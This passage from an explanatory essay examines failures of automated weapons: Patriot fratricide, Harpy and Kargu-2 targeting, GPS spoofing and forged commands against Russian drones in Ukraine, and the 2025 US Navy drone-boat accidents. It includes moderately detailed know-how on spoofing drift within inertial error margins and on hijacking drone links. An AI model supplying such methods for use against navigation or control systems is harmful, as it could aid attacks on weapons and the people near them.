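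The F/A-18 shootdown weakens the case for fixing the problem with a stronger veto, because commanders had just added one. With the launchers on standby, every shot should have required a human decision. This failed because the director did not have the battery's mode in mind, and his order to prepare caused it to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would not have launched anything. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it found that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley regards that judgment as hindsight. Even if the board was right, the director would have had to realise what his order had done and reverse it while the interceptors were in flight.

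A veto can also be too strict. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control but accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that operators could not keep up with a large salvo.

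Some of the proposed remedies did not depend on an operator's judgement. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, an area limit much like the depth limits on homing torpedoes. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Tornado's crew did not know their IFF had failed, so a warning would have let them follow the existing procedures for returning without it.

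The Army changed its training to include situations like those of 2003 and to show trainees how to check the system's classifications. But courses did not become much longer, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He concludes that a supervised weapon is, in practice, fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

### Looking for automation in other accidents

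A computerised weapon can kill its own side even when its software hasn't chosen the wrong target. On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun could aim under computer control, and early press reports suggested a possible software fault. A military inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. The exact sequence that made the gun swing and fire is less clear, but no public evidence shows that a computer selected the soldiers as targets. If the inquiry was right, the accident was more like Tang's circling torpedo than the Patriot shootdowns.

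Suspicion also quickly fell on automation in the 2026 war on Iran. On the morning of 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said a Kuwaiti Patriot was the likely cause.

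Later reports suggest that a piloted aircraft shot down the F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) repeats a report that one Kuwaiti jet fired three missiles. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated the Kuwaiti jet's role as fact, although the October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the losses only as friendly fire. If a pilot selected each F-15E as a target, the missiles were at most semi-autonomous, even if they guided themselves after launch.

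A Patriot was probably involved in another accident a week later, on 9 March, when an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, used video and the pattern of damage to trace the explosion to an interceptor, most likely from an American battery. They think a misfire is the best explanation. They also consider a launch at a false radar return, which would resemble Hawley's account of the F/A-18, but they have no direct evidence for it and do not establish which mode the battery was in.

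In the most recent case, which is still open, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary finding, which Slayton quotes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026), attributes the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", but does not identify the type of aircraft or explain how it selected its target. Toropin reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) that "incorrect targeting" is now the Pentagon's official replacement for "friendly fire"; the term could describe an error by either a pilot or a computer.

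## Attack drones from Harpy to Ukraine: coded targets and enemy misdirection

Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s, searches for and attacks the radars that air-defence batteries depend on, whereas a Patriot battery waits for targets to enter its airspace. *HARPY NG* (2025), a brochure from the drone's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

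### Harpy's rule

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a mission by the version in service in the 2000s:

1. The crew programs each drone with a route and a patrol area, and tests its seeker with a radar simulator.
2. A rocket booster launches the drone from a truck. It flies to the patrol area, where it can stay for several hours.
3. The seeker searches for radar signals. When it picks one up, the computer compares it with a stored library of hostile radars and ranks the threat.
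4. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically towards it and explodes just above the antenna.
5. If the radar goes silent before impact, the drone can break off and resume its patrol.
6. If it has found no radar by the end of the mission, it destroys itself over an area the crew chose beforehand.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) say in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a Harpy without a target can return to base for reuse, which may be true of other versions.

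Apart from the ranking of threats, the whole kill objective fits on one line:

attack if the drone is in its patrol area, and the signal matches the library, and the radar is still transmitting

Harpy's crew chooses a kind of target and an area, but not a particular radar. IAI advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, although it needs no machine learning.

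The rule doesn't account for people or surroundings, so a Harpy will dive at a radar whether its crew, a repair team or a group of prisoners is standing beside it, and whether it is in a desert or next to a hospital. Like most coded target profiles, the rule also doesn't specify who owns the radar. China and India, for example, both operate Harpy and have since bought the Russian S-400 air-defence system. A library entry for the S-400's radar could match friendly batteries as well as enemy ones.

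An enemy can also exploit the rule. The pre-launch test shows that a simulator can produce a signal the seeker accepts, so a decoy transmitter that copies the right radar might draw the drone away. Switching the radar off also works, but the battery then can't defend much.

The rule's narrowness is also its main safety feature. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, points out that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar. But an army needs another kind of sensor to hit vehicles, soldiers or radars that are switched off. IAI has added a camera to a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, which it offers both with full autonomy and with a person in the loop.

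### Kargu-2 in Libya

Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, uses a camera and machine learning to sort objects into classes such as "person" and "vehicle". It became famous because of a short passage in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The passage covers an offensive near Tripoli, begun in March 2020, in which the UN-backed government's forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

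The Panel listed Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey had sent to Libya in breach of the arms embargo, and described their programming. It didn't state that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone while disconnected from its operator, or that one had killed anyone. The word "or" in its account also leaves open which weapon carried out any particular attack. News outlets went further and reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

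Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge that made most of these points at the time. Even that article attributed "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces as a whole, whereas the Panel used the phrase for their Pantsir air-defence systems. The experts it quoted disagreed about how the targets were chosen. Kallenborn thought the Panel had heavily implied that machine learning chose them. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, said that Kargu-2 could be used that way but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had been. He also noted that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

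Turkey denied the account. According to the EurAsian Times (2021), STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, insisted that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the last moment. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a similar denial from İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement. Both men had a stake in the answer. Video of the attacks would not have settled the question because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 looks the same in flight whether or not a person is choosing its targets. Software logs might show the difference, but no one has published any.

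Güleryüz said in 2021 that autonomous technology was "not there yet", but in 2026 he advertised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by Kargu drones. STM (2026) announced that one operator had launched 20 Kargus with live warheads during a Turkish exercise on 20 May, and that the swarm had detected and classified targets by itself. These are the maker's claims. STM calls the targets "designated" without explaining who designated them, and it gives no hit rate.

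STM also claims that its drones can use one type of warhead against people and another against vehicles. But identifying a target as a person or vehicle doesn't show which side it belongs to. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, discusses other distinctions a camera may miss. Uniforms would help a classifier, but members of armed groups often don't wear them, and a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his land. An unconscious soldier is no longer a lawful target but may look much like one lying in wait. Software might recognise a dropped weapon as a sign of surrender, but some wounded soldiers can't drop their weapons.

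Nasu proposes using the drone only where commanders expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep them away. Commanders could also protect friendly troops by keeping them out of the area. Like the depth limits on homing torpedoes, this restricts where the objective applies but does not make the drone better at distinguishing targets. It also does not protect people who are wounded or surrendering, who are most likely to be where the fighting is.

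STM has since added a radio-signal seeker to Kargu. The company reports a test in which the drone located the pilot of a hostile drone by radio and dived on the position under an operator's control. Without the operator, such a weapon would share Harpy's inability to distinguish friendly signals from enemy ones, which matters because friendly drone pilots transmit too.

### Who picks the target in Ukraine

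Jamming has given both armies in Ukraine a reason to have the drone carry out more of the attack itself. A pilot who flies by video often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or comes close to a jammer. Ukrainian companies sell terminal-guidance modules for this stretch. Once the pilot marks a target on the screen, the attack continues even if the link fails. The module finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, much as the Mark 24 torpedo steered to balance the sound in its hydrophones.

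A drone with such a module is semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. That selection is also the main protection for friendly troops. But if the tracker switches from an enemy truck to a similar one nearby after the link is lost, the pilot can't correct it.

Kateryna Bondar, a think-tank analyst in Washington, reported in 2025 that on-board guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, so some of the gain may come from better pilots receiving the better drones. The hit rate also measures only how often a drone reaches the marked target, not how often the pilot marked the wrong one.

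The evidence on Russian drones is harder to interpret. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues report that the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, tracks targets with a Jetson TX2, a small commercial computer from the US company Nvidia. If an operator picks those targets, the Lancet would be semi-autonomous. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a later paper by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), describes the Lancet as identifying targets independently, though it attributes the drone's autonomous targeting to reports. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that the V2U, another Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself. Examining captured hardware can show what a drone is able to do, but not how often its crews let it select targets itself.

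Both papers express more concern about learned targeting than about weapons like Harpy, which the 2025 paper describes as predictable. One of its examples of failure is a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also warns that such failures are hard to detect, because an army may adjust a model to one setting and never field-test it in the others.

### How a false position moves a drone

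The Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds as the Geran, began with a much simpler objective. Its basic version flies to stored coordinates and explodes there. It can do this without recognising anything, but it has relied heavily on satellite navigation to determine its position.

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The drone's receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to find its distance from the satellite. With four satellites it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. An error of a millionth of a second in the travel time changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

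Jamming drowns these signals in noise. Spoofing replaces them. In the textbook version, a transmitter on the ground sends imitation signals that match the real ones at the drone's location but are slightly stronger. The receiver locks on to them, and at first the computed position is still correct. The transmitter then shifts the timing a little at a time, so that the computed position slides away from the true one. The autopilot sees an error that doesn't exist and corrects it by steering the other way:

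true position = planned position − false offset

If the false position drifts east at 5 metres per second, the autopilot steers the drone west at the same speed to keep the computed position on the planned route. After an hour the drone is 18 kilometres off course, while its navigation shows no error.

In *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024), John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, explains why the change has to be gradual. Russian drones carry Kometa-M, a receiver that can detect attempted jamming, but a slow drift is harder to detect. He thinks this is also why drones have ended up in Belarus and not back in Russia. A drone flying towards Kyiv needs only a moderate change of direction to reach Belarus, but would have to turn round to return to Russia.

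Some of the interference is cruder and appears to be broadcast over a wide area, not tailored to each drone. The Kyiv Post reports that during attacks, phones in Kyiv have shown their owners to be in Belarus, China or the Arctic Ocean. Oleh Katkov, a Ukrainian defence analyst, told the newspaper that a Shahed that loses its satellite signal flies past its target, leaves the jammed zone, recovers its position and turns back, sometimes repeating this until it runs out of fuel. Without a signal, a drone can also drift about 5 kilometres in the wind for every 100 it flies.

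### Where the drones went

Belarusian Hajun, an independent group that monitored military activity in Belarus, counted the Russian drones that crossed into the country. Vakulina gives the group's figures for July to November 2024. The December figure comes from Belarusian Hajun's *Review of military events in Belarus on December 23-January 5* (2025), and the January figure from *At least 94 Shaheds flew into Belarus in January* (2025).

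| Month | Russian drones recorded entering Belarus |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 9 |
| August 2024 | 12 |
| September 2024 | 27 |
| October 2024 | 49 |
| November 2024 | 151 |
| December 2024 | 145 |
| January 2025 | at least 94 |

The group's total for the second half of 2024 was 395, two more than the sum of the monthly figures. On the busiest night, 24–25 November, 38 of the 145 drones Russia launched crossed into Belarus, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Russian attack drones entered Belarus overnight, monitoring group says*.

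*Number of Russian drones that entered Belarus in 2024 revealed* (Babaiev, 2025) notes that the drones came from Russian as well as Ukrainian territory, so some may have been following planned routes rather than being diverted. *390 Russian Shaheds enter Belarus in 2024* (Espreso, 2025) reports that 36 of December's 145 flew on to Ukraine or Russia, and that observers lost track of the other 109. For the whole year, they confirmed only ten Shaheds shot down or crashed in Belarus and Latvia, and one damaged building.

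Ukraine's own figures are much larger. On 2 October 2024 its air force reported 23 of 105 drones as "lost", meaning that they had not been shot down but had not reached their targets either. Two months later it reported 50 of 110, or 45%. *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology*, an article from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that spoofing diverted 95 of 188 drones on 26 November. But Russia launched over 2,500 drones that month, so the 151 that entered Belarus were about 6% of the total. Most lost drones must have come down elsewhere, and many were probably decoys with no warhead and little fuel.

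Diversion lost its advantage during 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* estimates that the share of launches that hit something rose from 2–3% early in the year to about 17% in December (about 28% excluding decoys). Better navigation may explain part of the rise, but Russia also changed its tactics over the year.

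Some drones have come down in the country that launched them or in a third country. The Kyiv Post reports that a disrupted Shahed turned round and struck a high-rise building in the Russian city of Belgorod. Katkov says this happens because drones without a satellite signal follow a compass course, which sometimes takes them north. In September 2026 NATO jets shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania. The Lithuanian president said Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently knocked it off course (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026).

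### Diverting a drone is not commanding it

There is no sign that anyone aimed the strike on Belgorod, although it looks like a weapon turned against its owner. Using spoofing to make a drone hit a chosen place is much harder than using it to divert the drone. A Shahed attacks when its computed position matches the stored target T. To make it hit a different place H, the spoofer has to offset its computed position by T − H when it is over H, and usually doesn't know T. A spoofer who tracks the drone by radar could steer it roughly over H, but it might not dive there.

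This may partly reconcile Ukrainian officials' accounts of drones sent back to Russia and Belarus with the claim by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, that electronic warfare can't direct a Shahed to a specific area. A blog post, Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025), reports that spoofing has caused some Shaheds to land. Making a drone land would be closer to control than making it drift across a border, but still far from ordering an attack.

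Forged commands give an enemy more power over a drone than a forged position does. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that his unit poses as the operator of enemy drones and sends them false orders. For a time it ordered drones to reconnect, which made them drop their link to the real operator, fail to find a new one and fall. Secret describes only drones that fell, but if a drone accepted a forged order to attack chosen coordinates, an enemy could turn it on its own side. This would be misdirection rather than rebellion, because the drone would be following an order it had accepted as its operator's.

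### Countermeasures and their gaps

Authentication guards against forged orders. The operator and the drone share a secret key. For each order, the operator's equipment computes a short tag from the key, the text of the order and a counter. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the tags differ or the counter is out of date. The counter check stops an enemy from replaying a recorded genuine order. With a 32-bit tag, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. An enemy who sent 1,000 forgeries a second for an hour would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting one accepted, and longer tags make the chance negligible.

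But authentication can't make a jammed order arrive, and it protects only the signals that carry it. Ordinary civilian GPS signals have no authentication tag, so a drone could reject every forged order and still follow a forged position to the wrong country.

Each drone has to carry the key, and attack drones regularly fall into enemy hands. The Kyiv Post reports that fishermen and mushroom pickers often find lost Shaheds. Anti-tamper hardware stores the key in a chip that erases it if someone opens the case or interferes with the power supply. This delays the enemy, but an enemy who collects enough intact drones can experiment on them until they extract a key. If each drone has a different key, an extracted key compromises only that drone. If a chip erases its key by mistake, the drone will reject genuine orders as well as fake ones, including an order to stop.

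For false positions, designers can compare satellite navigation with something that an enemy can't easily transmit. Inertial sensors measure the drone's acceleration, and a computer adds it up twice to estimate position. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, the position error after time t is

½ × b × t²

With b at 0.001 metres per second squared, the error is 180 metres after ten minutes and about 6.5 kilometres after an hour. The drone can reject a satellite position that differs from the inertial one by more than this. A sudden jump will fail the test, but a spoofer who shifts the position gradually can stay inside the growing margin and move the drone about 6.5 kilometres in an hour. With sensors ten times worse, the margin grows to 65 kilometres. Many designs also use satellite positions to correct the inertial sensors in flight, which lets a spoofer shift both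 estimates together.

Navigating by camera avoids this growing error. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Gerans can compare the ground below with stored pictures, so they depend less on satellites. The method works best over distinctive terrain in clear weather. Cloud, darkness, snow or open water can leave the camera with little to match, and a battlefield may no longer look like the stored pictures.

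Antennas that suppress signals from chosen directions, such as from a jammer on the ground, can also help. STM advertises one for its swarms. In the standard design, an antenna with n elements can suppress signals from up to n − 1 directions, so an enemy can try to overwhelm it with more transmitters.

A geographic limit would stop a drone with working navigation from attacking if it strayed over its own side's territory. But if the drone's position has been spoofed, it applies the limit in the wrong place. A Shahed over Belgorod could compute that it was over Ukraine, and the limit would then allow it to attack. Harpy's patrol and self-destruct areas would also be misplaced if its navigation were wrong. A geographic limit therefore protects against misdirection only as well as the drone can determine its position independently of the spoofed signals.

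### Cutting the link

The surest way to protect a drone from jamming and forged orders is to give it no radio link. But then the operator can't call it back, even if the target turns out to be friendly or a ceasefire begins while it is in the air.

As a compromise, many drones use a link to an operator while it works and follow a stored rule when it fails. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, each of which has a 10% chance of heading for a friendly target. Jammers cut the link to 70 of them. An operator with a working link notices and stops 80% of mistakes.

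| Rule when the link fails | Enemy targets hit | Friendly targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 27 | 0.6 |
| Continue | 90 | 7.6 |

Continuing adds 63 hits on the enemy and seven on friends. If B is the benefit of an enemy hit and L is the loss from a friendly one, as in the earlier firing rule, continuing is worthwhile only if 63 × B > 7 × L, or L < 9 × B. A commander who weighs one friendly hit as heavily as twenty enemy hits should therefore abort, while one who weighs it as heavily as five should continue. A commander who fires only at cities where they have no friends should also continue.

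Russia's attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 may be an example. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's explanation that one Ukrainian system blocked satellite navigation over the city and another blocked the radio links of drones under direct control. According to Beskrestnov, the Shaheds therefore relied on their own guidance and target-finding systems and struck "anywhere". The 29 jet-powered drones killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged four apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy.

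Beskrestnov inferred this largely from the scattered pattern of the strikes, which could also have come from drones that had drifted or been hit by air defences. If he is right, jamming turned human-steered drones into autonomous weapons during the attack. It stopped Russian operators from choosing targets, but also from calling off a strike on an apartment building, which no one else could have done.

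Aborting has its own weakness, because an enemy can trigger it. Some drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit jams such a drone until it retreats, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. If a timer disarmed the warhead after ten minutes without contact, an enemy could defeat the drone by jamming it for ten minutes.

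Over short distances, both armies avoid the dilemma by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Radio jammers can't block the fibre, so the pilot can still veto a strike. The fibre can snag or break, and the spool limits the range to some tens of kilometres, so a Shahed flying hundreds of kilometres can't use one.

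## Drone boats off California, 2025: when the fallback is itself a hazard

Unlike a Shahed, a drone boat can stop when it loses contact with its operator. But in US Navy tests off California in 2025, boats that stopped became hazards to the vessels around them. In another test, a boat that should have stayed passive started moving and capsized a support boat with a man aboard.

These failures happened during tests of uncrewed boats, and no boat attacked anyone. In *Project Maven* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson reports that the people behind Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

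### Three failures in three months

The first failure happened in May but was the last to become public. According to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), the Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a failsafe. The idle boats became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day towing them to shore.

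The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* quotes the company's reply that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and that the stories were "clearly sourced" from competitors. Even if true, neither claim explains why the boats rejected their inputs.

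This many boats are unlikely to have failed for separate reasons. If each of 30 boats had an independent 10% chance of idling, 13 or more would idle in only about one exercise in 430,000. A shared cause, such as the configuration the sailors complained about, is much more likely.

The second failure happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. Support boats were towing several Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot boats made by BlackSea Technologies, out to sea to test control software from Anduril and from L3Harris, a large defence contractor. One GARC running L3Harris's software accelerated while still on its tow rope. It capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water, then turned back and sped towards the overturned boat. The captain of another towboat steered his boat between them, and a third boat picked up the man in the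 water, who escaped serious injury and declined medical attention. According to Manson, the episode lasted three minutes.

DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the GARC had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent it. Manson later wrote that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message releasing the lock that kept the boat out of autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. The two accounts are compatible, but releasing a lock does not necessarily switch on what it was blocking, and Manson does not explain that step, writing only that autonomy mode had "somehow turned on".

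The third failure came in July, when one boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, rode over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which Dawn republished, identified the makers as BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concluded from the video that the drifting boat was a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it was a GARC. Neither article names either boat's software supplier.

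An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from human error and software failure, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. This is plausible because one company often builds the boat and another supplies the software that steers it. The U.S. Navy also wants different kinds of boat to work together, and each new pairing adds an interface that can fail. The Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) describes a project to control mixed groups of uncrewed vessels, for which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit bought eight extra prototypes.

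### Safe for whom

The failsafe on the May boats worked as intended and put them in their safe state. It is less clear whether the July boat reached its safe state, because "stalled" could mean either a deliberate fallback or a breakdown. Either way, it was a stationary obstacle in the path of the boat that hit it.

No fallback is safe for every kind of machine:

| Fallback | Boat | Aircraft | Munition |
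|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Floats, but drifts and gets in the way | A quadcopter drops; a fixed-wing aircraft glides down | A missile falls and a torpedo may sink, perhaps still armed |
| Hold position | Needs engine power and a reliable position | Hovers or circles until its energy runs out | Possible for some loitering munitions, impossible for most missiles |
| Return home | May cross shipping lanes or enter a crowded harbour | May look like an attack to air-defence crews | Brings a warhead back towards its own side |
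| Disarm | Prevents an explosion but not a collision | Prevents an attack but not a crash | Often the best choice, but an enemy may recover the weapon |
| Self-destruct | Endangers any vessel nearby | Drops debris on whoever is below | Leaves no live warhead, but needs an empty area |

Idling suits a boat better than an aircraft because a boat stays afloat. Alone in open sea, an idling boat is fairly safe for a while, but a half-knot current would carry it about 11 kilometres in 12 hours, so someone has to collect it before it reaches a shipping lane or the shore. Holding position prevents the drift, but the boat needs a running engine and has to know where it is, and a fault could affect either. If its navigation signals are spoofed, it would hold the wrong position.

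In a group, an idle boat also can't get out of the way of the others. The GARC's advertised speed is 22 knots, or about 11.3 metres per second. At that speed, a boat that detects a stationary one 80 metres ahead has about seven seconds to turn or stop. If its software predicts where other boats will be from their last known speed, it may steer for a gap that no longer exists. The stopped boat can broadcast that it has stopped if the fault hasn't disabled its radio. Otherwise the moving boats have to detect it with their own sensors.

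Returning home is a sensible default for an unarmed survey drone, but it can also be a hazard because friendly defences may mistake the returning aircraft for an enemy. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a crewed Tornado that was flying home. An uncrewed aircraft whose transponder had failed along with its radio link would be at least as hard to recognise. A returning munition also endangers its operators unless its warhead disarms first, and circling torpedoes have hit the vessels that fired them. Self-destruction over a chosen area, as in Harpy, avoids the return but is safe only if the area is empty.

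### What a boat does when the link fails

Engineers usually write a fallback as a state machine, a list of conditions the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Lost-link logic is the part that handles a failing connection to the operator. The example below is simplified and does not describe any particular Navy boat. The control station sends a short message every second, and the boat counts how many in a row it has missed.

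| State | The boat enters it after | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|
| Link present | 5 valid messages in a row | Follows the operator's orders |
| Link degraded | 3 missed messages | Slows to 5 knots and starts no new task |
| Link lost | 15 missed messages | Disarms any weapon, holds position and tries a backup radio |
| Timeout | 10 minutes without a message | Travels to a recovery point chosen beforehand |

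A boat doing 22 knots covers 34 metres before it enters the degraded state. If it then slowed at once, it would travel about another 31 metres before declaring the link lost. Without the degraded state, it would cover 170 metres before that point.

Shorter limits would stop the boat sooner but also cause more false alarms. If a fifth of the messages fail at random, the boat will miss three in a row about 23 times an hour, but it will almost never miss 15. Slowing down is therefore a mild response that can happen often, while holding position is reserved for failures that are probably real. The boat waits for five good messages before returning to normal, so that a patchy link doesn't make it speed up and slow down every few seconds. After a timeout, a careful designer would also require the operator to confirm the mission before the boat resumed it, because ten minutes is long enough for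 a friendly ship to move into the area.

This logic might not have detected the fault in May. Those boats "rejected their inputs", which suggests that messages were arriving but the boats were not accepting them. A count of missed messages only detects messages that fail to arrive, so a link can pass the test while every order fails. The designer needs a separate check that the boat has accepted and carried out its last order, and a separate fallback if it hasn't.

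The fallback also has to work when many boats fail together. Sending a dozen boats to the same recovery point at once could cause the collisions the fallback was supposed to prevent. Separate recovery points and staggered departure times would help, but both depend on the boats still being able to determine their positions.

### A boat that does not know it is under tow

In June the link was working. The operators' rule was to keep autonomy off until the boats were well out to sea, so the GARC began in a good safe state for a boat under tow, with its engine in neutral and its autonomy locked. Manson reports that, once active, the software required the boat to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. That is a reasonable rule in open water. Suppose the tow rope was 20 metres long (the real length is not public):

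1. The operator's mistaken message releases the lock, and autonomy mode comes on. The boat has just received a valid message, so lost-link logic leaves it in "link present".
2. The software compares the distance to the nearest object, the towboat, with its limit. The boat is 60 metres too close, so it accelerates away.
3. The rope goes tight at 20 metres. The boat can't satisfy the rule however hard it pulls, and the software has no representation of a rope that would tell it to stop trying.
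4. A boat pulling outwards on a rope tends to swing along an arc. This matches Manson's description of the GARC speeding up, slowing down and crossing in front of the towboat in semicircles.
5. When the GARC is off to one side, the rope pulls the towboat sideways. A strong enough sideways pull will roll a small boat over.

The last two steps are inferences from the geometry, because the published accounts don't give the forces or the exact path. The 80-metre rule also doesn't explain why the GARC then turned back towards the capsized boat, since the rule should have kept it pulling away. Manson says the reason is unclear. She writes that the drone had "gone rogue", but nothing in her account suggests that it rebelled. The distance rule, which applies to a towboat and its captain as it does to any other obstacle, is enough to explain the first pull.

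If the GARC had lost its link, most of the usual fallbacks would have made things worse. Trying to hold position would have pulled it against the towboat, and trying to return home would have dragged the towboat along. The only good response was to put the engine in neutral, which is more or less what the May boats did when they became a hazard. A designer could add a "tow" state in which neutral is the only fallback, but the boat would then need a reliable way to tell that it is under tow, such as a sensor on the towing point or a switch that the crew sets.

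The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the GARC. The Navy's larger experimental vessels have carried people to do this. Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy* reports that safety staff on the Overlord test ships disabled them 13 times in the Pacific. Nobody was aboard the GARC, so only a remote operator could have overridden it, and a remote operator's command had caused the June incident.

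### What changed afterwards

The Navy halted the June activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures. According to Manson, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its operating mode prominently. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons.

With the button, one mistaken message should no longer be enough. If operators send such a message on one tow in 1,000, and crews leave the button in the wrong position on one tow in 100, both mistakes will happen on about one tow in 100,000, provided they are independent. They may not be, because a crew that is running late and believes the boat is already far enough out could make both mistakes for the same reason.

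The mode display addresses a problem that also contributed to the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, when an officer lost track of a Patriot battery's mode. A towboat captain who can see that autonomy is on has a chance to cut the rope. But the GARC lurched without warning, so the display would help mainly if the mode changed some time before the boat moved.

Other responses concerned contracts and management. By August 2025, according to Reuters, the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused an L3Harris software contract worth nearly $20 million, and the Navy's buying office for drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks. L3Harris stood by the safety of its product. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Retools Its Unmanned Programs for Speed* (2025) reports that the Navy moved more responsibilities out of that office in September. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office,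 Congress's audit agency, published a critical report, *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). But this was the public version of a classified report from March 2025, before any of the three failures, and it covered how the Navy organises and invests in such systems, so it can't show whether the new button works.

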